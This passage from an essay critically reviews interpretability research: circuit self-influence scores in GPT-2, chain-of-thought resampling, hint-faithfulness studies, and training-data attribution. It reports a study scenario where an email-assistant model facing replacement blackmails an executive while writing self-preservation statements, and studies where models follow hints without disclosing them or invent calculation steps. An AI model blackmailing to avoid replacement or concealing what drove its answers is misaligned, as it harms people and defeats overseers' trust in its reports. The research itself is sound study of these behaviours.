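Next, they looked for circuits. They treated each attention head and MLP as a node, which gave 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. They ranked the edges with edge attribution patching (EAP), its integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG), and a version of EAP-IG that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the loss (EAP-IG-KL). With each method, they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges.

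Finally, they computed self-influence for each token in each layer, using only the weights in the circuit. Restricting the calculation in this way was meant to make it affordable, though the circuits that performed well still contained about 35 per cent of the model's parameters. To approximate the inverse Hessian, they used the series

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

after scaling H down where necessary. This is the same idea as LiSSA.

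They illustrate the results with a short prompt that begins "Then, Christina and Amy went to the restaurant" and ends with "Amy gave a ring to". The correct answer is Christina. On their account, the early layers identify the names, the middle layers interpret "gave" to mean that Amy is giving something to someone else, and the final layers combine this information to infer the recipient. They conclude that GPT-2's reasoning has a hierarchical structure that resembles human reasoning.

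The circuits vary in quality. Zhang and colleagues report that circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance, but this can't be true of all three methods, because they also report that EAP never reached 60 per cent. The other two methods passed 80 per cent with about 800 edges.

EAP also missed heads that seem necessary for the task. Wang and colleagues had identified three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10. The EAP circuit with 1,000 edges includes only the layer 10 head, while the EAP-IG-KL circuit includes all three with 100 edges. Fine-tuning may have shifted some of their function to other heads, but Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this.

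All three sets of scores describe GPT-2 reading the same sentence, and the method used to search for circuits doesn't change how quickly the model decides. The differences between the scores therefore show, at most, that the scores depend on the search method. The paper instead interprets them as differences in reasoning. It takes EAP's scores to indicate faster decisions that may miss nuances, and the other two sets to indicate a more gradual build-up suited to reasoning in several steps.

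### Do the scores fit the story?

Zhang and colleagues posted their paper on 13 February 2025 and revised it the next day. The revised version includes their full scores for three sentences, so anyone can check the paper's interpretation against them. The table gives some of the scores for the Christina sentence, using the EAP-IG circuit. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11, as in the rest of the paper's scores.

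| Token | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina | 1.318 | 0.114 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.431 |
| Amy (first) | 0.695 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| went | 0.472 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.207 | 0.501 |
| to | 0.589 | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.201 | 0.486 |
| the | 0.393 | 0.122 | 0.128 | 0.181 | 0.472 |
| Amy (second) | 0.695 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| gave | 0.408 | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.209 | 0.499 |

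The claim that names come first has some support. Christina and Amy have the two highest scores in layer 0 for all three circuits. In another sentence, about Anthony and Jose, Anthony also has the highest layer-0 score. But in the third sentence, which begins "Then, Danielle and Andrew had a lot of fun" and ends "Andrew gave a computer to", the result depends on the circuit. Danielle has the highest layer-0 score of any token with EAP-IG (1.090) and the lowest with EAP (0.163). Andrew's score is in the lower half for both circuits.

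Even a consistently high score wouldn't show that the model had identified the names as people in the story. The names are more or less arbitrary, so no model can predict them reliably, and tokens that are hard to predict tend to produce large gradients.

The evidence for the second stage, in which the model interprets the verb, is weaker. In every layer from 3 to 7 of the EAP-IG circuit, "went" and "to" score at least as high as "gave", even though going to a restaurant has nothing to do with who receives the ring. The differences are also tiny. In layer 7, for example, the scores are 0.169 for "to", 0.168 for "went" and 0.167 for "gave".

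In the last layer, where the model is supposed to infer the recipient, every token in the Christina sentence scores between 0.43 and 0.50. Christina, the right answer, scores lowest, and Amy scores second lowest. Every token gains influence in the final layers, including "gave" and "Amy", whose gains Zhang and colleagues point out. Even the score for "the" nearly doubles between the last two layers, from 0.240 to 0.472. The published scores for this sentence stop at "gave" and leave out "a ring to". They therefore omit the token that matters most to the last stage of the proposed reasoning, the final "to", where GPT-2 chooses the name.

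(Nor do the scores for this sentence support the contrast between a hasty circuit and two gradual ones. In layers 10 and 11, all three circuits give exactly the same scores.)

#### Two Amys, one score

The two occurrences of "Amy" have the same score, to three decimal places, in every layer and in all three circuits. The known circuit works by telling the two occurrences apart, and a score that is identical for both can't show how it does so. It is therefore hard to treat the score as an account of how the model does the task.

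As in the Christina sentence, the two occurrences of "Jose" have identical scores throughout. The scores for the two occurrences of "Andrew" differ only by 0.009 in one layer of one circuit, and in an entry of 1456 that is presumably a misprint for 1.456. The sentence about Jose ends "Jose decided to give it to", and the two occurrences of "to" have the same scores in every layer, even though the model has to produce "give" after the first and the recipient's name after the second.

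One would expect the scores to differ even without knowing the circuit. GPT-2's attention heads can use only the text up to the current token, so they have the whole first sentence available at the second "Amy" but only "Then, Christina and" before the first. The activations at the two positions, and the gradients that depend on them, should therefore differ.

#### A twentyfold jump

The scores for one layer can also change greatly from one sentence to the next. In layer 2 of the EAP-IG circuit, every token scores between 0.11 and 0.14 in the Christina sentence and between 2.3 and 2.9 in the Danielle sentence, about twenty times as much. With EAP, the layer 2 scores hardly change, but the layer 4 scores rise about elevenfold.

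Someone might suspect that layer 2 simply does more work on the second sentence. The opening words count against this. Both sentences begin with "Then" and a comma, and since GPT-2 can't look ahead, its activations at those two tokens are the same in both. Their scores in layer 2 are not:

| Token | Christina sentence | Danielle sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Then | 0.129 | 2.637 |
| , | 0.117 | 2.505 |

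So a token's score can rise twentyfold even when the model's computation at that token hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues don't comment on the jump. Comparing a token's scores across layers is risky if a whole layer's scale can shift this much between two similar sentences. In the Danielle sentence, a reader who relied on the largest scores would conclude that most of the reasoning happens in layer 2, or in layer 4 with a different circuit.

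#### A partial match with the known circuit

One pattern does resemble what Wang and colleagues found. In the Danielle sentence, the final "to" has the highest EAP-IG score of any token in layers 7, 8 and 9. The late part of Wang and colleagues' circuit also acts at the final "to", through heads in layers 7 to 10.

But it also has the highest score in layers 2 to 6, before those heads act. In the Jose sentence, the highest score in layers 7 to 11 belongs to "decided", a word with no obvious role in choosing between the names. A match in one sentence out of three, which starts five layers too early, is weak evidence that self-influence reveals the steps of the model's reasoning.

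#### What the numbers are

It is also unclear exactly what Zhang and colleagues computed. Their formula for self-influence has a minus sign in front,

−∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

which is the usual convention for the effect on the loss. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, this can never be positive, yet every score they print is positive. They may have dropped the sign, which would leave the rankings unchanged, but they don't say so.

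Zhang and colleagues' series for the inverse Hessian fails if the loss doesn't curve upwards in every direction. Where the curvature is zero, every term is 1, so the sum keeps growing as terms are added. Where it is −0.1, the terms themselves grow (1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on). Practitioners usually prevent this with damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian, but Zhang and colleagues mention neither, and they don't state how many terms they used. Their formula takes the Hessian with respect to the weights, but they describe multiplying by it using derivatives with respect to the input tokens, which may only be loose notation.

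Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same dataset they used for the analysis, which is unusual for a study of reasoning. This makes it easier to interpret self-influence in its ordinary sense, as a measure of how much the model would gain from more training on a sentence it has already seen. It also means the scores may partly reflect how well the model has memorised the sentences.

### How to test the scores

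Zhang and colleagues tested their circuits by measuring how well the model performed when only the circuit's edges carried information from the original sentence. They didn't run a similar test of whether changing a token or activation with a high self-influence score affects the answer more than changing one with a low score. The proposed reasoning steps come from interpreting the scores, so even if they sound right, we don't know whether they are faithful to the model's reasoning.

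They acknowledge different limitations, namely that the results come mainly from GPT-2 and a single task, so they may not carry over to other models and tasks, and that self-influence takes a lot of computation. These are reasonable concerns for a method that works, but their explanation hasn't yet been shown to hold even for the one model and task they studied.

The study compares three ways to find circuits and gives a recipe for computing something like self-influence inside a circuit. The two integrated-gradients versions did clearly better than EAP. If the self-influence scores are correct, they show where further training on these sentences would most affect the weights. That could help someone study what fine-tuning changes, but the scores don't show the steps the model takes.

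The paper appeared in the *Findings* of NAACL 2025 and seems to have no published replications or replies. A proper test would not be especially difficult, because the task comes with pairs of sentences designed for patching. For example, one sentence begins "When Amy and Laura got a snack" and ends "Laura decided to give it to". Its counterpart has "Amy decided" instead, which changes the right answer from Amy to Laura. Researchers could run the first sentence, replace the activation at one token and one layer with the matching activation from the second, and record how much this reduces Amy's lead over Laura in the model's predictions. Repeating this for every token and layer would give a grid of measured effects to compare with the grid of self-influence scores.

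If the scores track the model's reasoning, the two grids should have a high rank correlation. The large effects should also appear roughly where the known circuit predicts, at the second "Laura" in the earlier layers and at the final "to" from about layer 7. To justify computing the inverse Hessian, self-influence would also have to beat simpler scores, such as the size of the gradient without the Hessian, or the gradient of the lead multiplied by the change in activation, which EAP already uses.

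The claim about the verb needs a separate test, because "decided to give" is the same in both sentences. One could replace the middle-layer activation at "gave" in the Christina sentence with the verb's activation from a sentence that uses a different verb. If GPT-2 uses "gave" to determine who receives the ring, this should reduce Christina's lead, and doing the same to "went" should matter much less. Finding no difference would count against the claim, though other parts of the network might be compensating.

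An even simpler check follows from the linear model. Researchers could run GPT-2 once on the Christina sentence and compute self-influence twice, first with Christina as the correct answer and then with Amy. The activations would be identical because the label doesn't affect what the model does. If the ranking of the tokens changed substantially, it would depend on the label as well as on the model's computation, and the two rankings could not both be the model's thought process.

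## Which steps of a written chain of thought move the answer?

A reasoning model runs all its layers for every token it writes, so explaining one pass explains only one token. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 48-layer model whose solutions to mathematics problems averaged about 4,200 tokens, or some 200,000 layer computations per solution. Each token also becomes input for the tokens after it, so results can also pass from one step to the next through the text.

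The software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different chains of thought and different answers. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain is therefore not enough to explain a model's decision. On this view, a sentence matters if it changes which continuations are likely.

### Removing or resampling a sentence

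The simplest way to score a sentence is to force the model to answer just before and just after it, then compare the answers. This gives too low a score to sentences that introduce a step the model has yet to carry out. If a model has just written that it will check its result another way, it hasn't done the check yet, so the forced answer will be the same as before.

Resampling avoids this by letting the model continue. Bogdan and colleagues did it as follows:

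1. Cut the chain just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first group, discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
4. Compare how often each final answer occurs in the two groups.

Suppose the model always answers 19 or 20, and answers 19 in 30 per cent of continuations without the sentence and in 80 per cent with it. The sentence's importance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers, which is 0.58 here.

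Without the third step, a model that nearly always writes the same sentence would produce two nearly identical groups. But when a model repeats itself this way, few continuations survive the filter and the estimate becomes very noisy, as Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. Resampling also takes a lot of compute. A chain of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, needs about 14,400 continuations.

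### Plans and second thoughts

Bogdan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten competition problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem and had GPT-4o sort the sentences by function. Sentences that carried out calculations mattered most when importance was measured with forced answers. Resampling instead gave the highest importance to sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking. This makes sense if the model usually carries out a calculation once it has planned it, because resampling would then attribute the calculation's effect to the plan.

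One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. This is wrong because 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of ending with the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point does not reveal the importance of sentence 13 at all.

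The researchers also looked for important sentences by examining the model's attention heads. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and those sentences were again mostly plans, backtracking and checks. In a third test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed.

The three methods agree rather weakly, though Bogdan and colleagues take their agreement as evidence for all three. Both internal methods had an average rank correlation of about 0.2 with resampling, and the blocking test reached 0.34 when only sentences fewer than five apart were compared. The researchers reply that the methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy, which seems fair. The results suggest that certain kinds of sentence matter more, but they don't justify much confidence in the score of any one sentence. The study also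 used only ten problems, which the model solved about half the time, so its reasoning probably had more turning points than usual.

### Edits the model would never make

Editing the text, for example by changing "7 - 4 = 3" to "7 - 4 = 5", can give misleading results because the model would hardly ever write that 5 itself and may detect the mistake. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gave a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction.

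Macar and colleagues tested how much artificial edits distort the results. In their scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model sometimes resorts to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had little effect on the rate of blackmail. When the researchers instead resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped completely.

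This is a good reason to distrust a small effect from an artificial edit, but I am less sure that unfamiliarity is the whole explanation.

A sentence the model writes at that point probably also fits the details of the case better than a handwritten one, so it may simply be a better argument.

### Steps that come back, and steps that were never in doubt

A model may also repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the chain, and measured its importance using only those chains. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the decision in any of the four reasoning models tested, while plans had more effect. So these statements seem to explain the blackmail poorly,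 although a model could still act to preserve itself without writing that down.

Other steps score zero because the model was always going to take them. Du and colleagues measure a step's advantage,

A = Q − V

where V is the probability of reaching the chain's original answer just before the step, and Q is the same probability just after it. If a model reliably works out 7 - 4 = 3 whenever it needs to, writing it down changes nothing about where the chain is heading, and the step's advantage is zero. The model might still fail without it. Du and colleagues accept this and regard advantage as a measure of what a step adds to the expected outcome, not of whether the solution needs it.

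By this measure, few steps matter. When Qwen3-1.7B solved mathematics problems with its thinking mode off, only about 2 per cent of steps clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points, and the share was lower with thinking mode on.

It is hard to tell from reading a chain of thought which steps move the answer. In one chain, two steps raised the possibility of a mistake in similar words. The first made no difference, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Du and colleagues trained models to find the steps that matter from the text alone. Among the 0.5 per cent of steps that each model rated highest, 55 to 60 per cent of those in incorrect solutions did matter, compared with only 8 to 16 per cent of those in correct solutions.

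Du and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion that doesn't follow from their results. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24 to 61 per cent, and they infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But they estimate the probability of a correct answer at the first step by letting the model write out its reasoning. A model that needed every line of its working, and always got it right, would also have a probability close to 100 per cent at that step.

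### AttriCoT

Wei and colleagues developed a method called AttriCoT that needs much less compute because it generates no new text. It splits the prompt and the model's output into units, such as sentences, deletes one unit, and runs the model once over what remains. This gives the average log-probability of the tokens in every later unit. After repeating this for each unit, AttriCoT fits a linear model for each output unit t:

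log-probability of t ≈ γ + Σ β_s × (1 if unit s is present, 0 if not)

The sum runs over the units before t, and β_s is the importance of unit s for t. By default, AttriCoT deletes only one unit at a time. The fit is then exact (unless an optional penalty on large coefficients is added), and β_s is the drop in log-probability when s is missing. If "3 * 7 = 21" has an average log-probability of −0.1 with "7 - 4 = 3" before it and −0.6 without it, the importance of "7 - 4 = 3" is 0.5.

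Deleting one unit at a time misses redundant steps. Suppose two sentences both state that the bracket equals 3, and the log-probability falls from −0.1 to −2.1 only if both are missing. Each sentence then scores 0. A second version of AttriCoT also deletes random pairs, and if it deleted this pair, the linear model would give each sentence a score of 1. But it tries only as many pairs as there are units. With 144 units, it would have a 1.4 per cent chance of trying any particular pair, which may be why it was only slightly better.

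The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. A chain of 144 sentences takes roughly 150 runs over existing text, while resampling it takes 14,400 new continuations.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), questions from 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). For each output unit, they deleted up to 20 per cent of the preceding units, starting with those a method ranked highest, and plotted the fall in log-probability. A larger area under this curve means the text depended more on the units the method ranked highest. The table gives the areas for GSM8K, using the best version of each alternative method for each model.

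| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT with pairs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Sentence masking from *Thought Anchors* | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model to rank the units | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Changing attention in one layer | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

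AttriCoT's lead over masking is between 3 and 19 per cent here. On ZebraLogic, the lead is under 4 per cent for three models, and masking is slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B. The gap between either method and asking a language model is much larger, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that little can be learned from the text about which steps matter.

The test favours AttriCoT because both delete units and measure log-probability. The unit that the default version ranks first is by definition the one whose deletion causes the largest drop. Masking instead measures the change in the whole distribution over next tokens. Wei and colleagues didn't compare AttriCoT with resampling, so we don't know whether its top units are also the ones that change a chain's final answer. AttriCoT's scores are based on the probability of the exact words that followed, and deleting a sentence might affect the wording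 without affecting the answer.

### Do models mention the hints they follow?

Another approach is to add a cue to the prompt that could bias the answer, then check whether the model mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts where the right answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, but they never mentioned the pattern in their explanations.

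*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models. But when Chen, Benton and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had changed its answer only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

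In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The rates at which the models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the two earlier figures were not typical of reasoning models. The exact rates depend on how mentions are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

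A model may also acknowledge a hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its user-facing answer. In 11.8 per cent, it acknowledged the hint in neither.

A model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) checked whether 15 open-weight models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, stated a decision to tailor their answers to the user's preferences, such as political views. All 15 did so less often when the preference came from a tool's output than when the same text was in the user's message. They also did so less often when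 they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them state the decision more often.

Chance may explain some of this gap. Gema and colleagues counted an answer as following the preference if it took the preferred side and the model had taken no firm position without the cue, so some answers could have matched by coincidence. If models give less weight to tool outputs, more of the matching answers in that condition would be coincidences, and the model would have had no decision to report in those cases.

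Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give reasoning to support each answer.

### Hints that work through the text

A hint can change a model's answer through the chain of thought even when the chain never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice problems on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each problem, they picked a chain that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the first part of the chain.

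The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the chain, although it could no longer see the hint. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Across all the chains Macar and colleagues collected, "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in those written with a hint, so the model seems to have reconsidered less. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the steps do lead to the answer but the hint influences which steps the model takes.

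Du and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting the answer. Without the cue, 58 per cent of responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, compared with only 15 per cent with it. But they left the cue in the prompt while they resampled, so the model could still use it at any point. Macar and colleagues removed the cue, so it could affect the answer only through the text already written. Both results could hold for the same chain if the cue and the text it produced were each enough to lead to the answer, because the text would then seem to matter only when the cue was removed.

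A hint that the model doesn't mention can also lead it to make up a step. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The internal trace showed the model working backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce it. The written step had a role in reaching the answer, but the model hadn't done the calculation it appeared to report. Resampling could show that such a step mattered, but showing that it was made up takes evidence from inside the network, such as the results of patching.

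### Training a model to name its influences

Models might be able to learn to report what influenced them. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which a new training reward leads models to mention a hint more openly in their reasoning. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, instead trained the statement users see at the end of an answer, and tested it more thoroughly.

They first tested whether a piece of information had influenced the model's answer. They asked a question with the information included, such as a user's suggested answer, then asked it four more times without it. If the model had given the suggested answer but gave it at most once without the suggestion, they called the suggestion influential. If the model hadn't followed the suggestion, or gave the same answer at least three times without it, they called it non-influential. They left out the cases in between.

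A good attribution statement names the information that influenced the answer and omits the rest. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on these two tasks, so a model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. Most rarely named the suggestion. When it was influential, Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 10 per cent of cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 17 per cent. GPT-5 mini named it in 71 per cent of those cases, but also in 65 per cent of cases where it had made no difference.

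The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses and rewrites only the last line, which begins "RELIED ON:". The new line names the information if it was influential and otherwise reads "none". The model then trains on the corrected responses. Zhou and colleagues compared this with several alternatives on Qwen3-8B, using 105 trivia questions kept out of training.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Balanced accuracy of the final statement |
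|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 |
| Told to name only information that changed its answer | 0.51 |
| Trained to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning | 0.50 |
| Trained with CREDIT on shuffled labels | 0.50 |
| Trained with CREDIT | 0.86 |
| Trained with CREDIT on the answer section only | 0.88 |

The shuffled labels show that the model didn't improve merely by learning the format. More surprisingly, the model in the third row scored 0.74 when the researchers judged its reasoning, but the acknowledgment didn't carry over to its final statement.

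The headline figure of 0.86 or 0.88 is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions. The rule does well because models seldom arrive at a wrong suggestion by themselves. Answers that match the suggestion are harder to judge, since the model would have given some of them anyway. On these, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77, a real gain over the rule, which can do no better than chance.

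The skill transferred only partly to other sources. After training on suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers, Qwen3-8B also improved on claims of expertise, from 0.68 to 0.79, but hardly at all on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered its score for crediting tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53.

These statements predict what would happen if someone removed a piece of information from the prompt. They don't identify the steps by which the information affected the answer, and a model might learn to make such predictions partly by judging how likely it was to know the answer already. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model observes its own computation. Some responses contained a draft of the statement in the reasoning. After training, the final line contradicted that draft in 26 per cent of these responses, up from 2 per cent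 before.

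## Can a cause in the training data explain a decision the model makes now?

One simple argument is that a document with a high influence score explains how the model reached its answer, because the document shaped the weights that produced the answer.

The claim about the document needs checking in each case. A score only estimates the effect of a small change in how much the document counts, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* found that larger changes did not reliably have the predicted effects. The claim about the weights is true but explains little about any one answer, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers. An accurate score would still show that the document pushes the weights in a direction that favours this answer. That would help explain why the model tends to give the answer, but not how it reaches it.

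### Structuring and triggering causes

In the 1980s, the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, a distinction that helps here. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) calls an event a triggering cause if it comes before an effect that regularly follows it. A structuring cause is whatever made the trigger have that effect. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor's motion, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

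For a language model, the prompt is the triggering cause and training is the structuring cause. Influence scores for training documents therefore concern structuring causes. Removing a hint from the prompt tests a triggering cause. So does resampling a sentence in a chain of thought, because each sentence the model writes helps trigger the next. Patching and circuit analysis examine the computation between the trigger and the output.

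Self-influence fits awkwardly into this scheme, because Zhang and colleagues applied a formula for structuring causes to a prompt, which acts as a trigger.

Someone can know how training shaped a model and which input triggered a decision without knowing how the model reached it. Similarly, someone could know that an electrician wired a thermostat to a heater, and that the heater came on because the room got cold, without knowing whether the thermostat uses a bending metal strip or a digital sensor. An account of a model's reasoning has to describe the mechanism inside the model.

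According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many of Dretske's critics also complained that he had explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, when they wanted to know what the state's content does on each occasion. Influence scores have a similar limitation, because they describe a tendency of the model rather than a particular occasion on which it answered. They measure effects on the log-probability of a text, which has a value whether or not the model ever writes that text. For example, one could compute the scores for 22 as the answer to (7 - 4) * 7 even if the model has always answered 21.

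### The same data, different algorithms?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that training data doesn't determine the algorithm a network learns. If so, a structuring cause may not even point to the process behind a decision. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. With 12 in place of 59, this is clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 = 1.

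Researchers concluded that two networks had learned different algorithms from the same data, though both always gave the right answer. Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles. One algorithm, the "clock", adds the angles of those points. For example, on a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding them gives 390 degrees, which is 30 after a full turn, the position of 1.

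The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line, like finding the right slice of a pizza. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, as does the midpoint of 12 and 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195 degrees, on the other half of the same line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre.

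The pizza network overcame this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, the pizza network's accuracy was 91.4 per cent and the clock network's was 100 per cent. For each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's outputs, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

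McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They regard the clock and the pizza as two versions of one algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one the sets have in common.

For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They found nearly identical representations in the clock and pizza networks, both shaped like the pizza's disc. The clock network's activations also depended on the distance between the two numbers, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible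 in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

The original example is therefore weaker than it seemed, and it was never a direct test of influence scores. Those scores depend on the network as well as the data, and the two networks differed in their attention (fixed in the pizza network, learned in the clock). The scores might have differed too, but Zhong and colleagues didn't compute any. Still, everyone in the dispute knew exactly what task the networks had trained on, and they had to examine the networks because they couldn't tell from the task alone which algorithm each had learned.

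Influence scores can be just as ambiguous. If texts that explain subtraction score highly and texts containing "7 - 4 = 3" don't, the model may be applying a procedure, as Ruis and colleagues inferred from a similar pattern, or it may be recognising a subtraction problem and looking the answer up in a memorised table. In the second case, the explanatory texts would strengthen the recognition step, and the table entry would be too common in the training data for any single text to have much influence on it.

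### A thousand sufficient causes

A small model shows how completely influence scores can miss a shared cause. Suppose a model with one weight θ chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It trains on n identical documents that state the right answer, with a mild penalty on large weights, so it minimises

n log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.005 θ²

| Documents | Probability of the right answer (per cent) |
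|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.99 |
| 999 | 99.99 |
| 10 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 96.6 |
| 0 | 50 |

The model learned the answer only from these 1,000 documents, and any one of them would have been enough. With all of them in place, the influence formula correctly estimates that removing one would lower the log-probability by about 0.00000008. Adding up the 1,000 estimates gives about 0.00008, but removing all the documents lowers the log-probability by 0.69, more than 8,000 times as much.

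*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that adding up individual scores ignores interactions between examples and can count near-duplicates several times. This repeated counting happens in this model if someone scores documents before adding them to the training data. Each copy looks valuable before the model has learned anything, but after the first copy the rest contribute little.

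David Lewis's *Causation* discusses a related problem, in which one event causes another even though a backup cause would have produced the same effect without it. The training documents differ in that all of them act together, but in both cases something may be a cause even if removing it changes nothing.

The obvious remedy is to remove documents in groups, but researchers first need to know which documents teach the same thing, and they can't tell that from a list of individual scores.

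Redundancy also occurs in real networks. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, they make B more likely after the next A. In Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, the researchers scored training examples by their influence on these heads during the period when the heads formed. Masking the most influential examples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed the heads' development, while masking random ones had little effect. The delayed heads eventually reached similar strength, so the top-ranked examples mainly affected how fast the heads formed. In another test, an induction head still developed when the researchers masked a random 95 per cent of the examples in that period.

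### Causes that look like noise

Even a correct ranking can mislead a person who reads the top examples. The clearest reason to worry is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025: a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
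2. Discard any output that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

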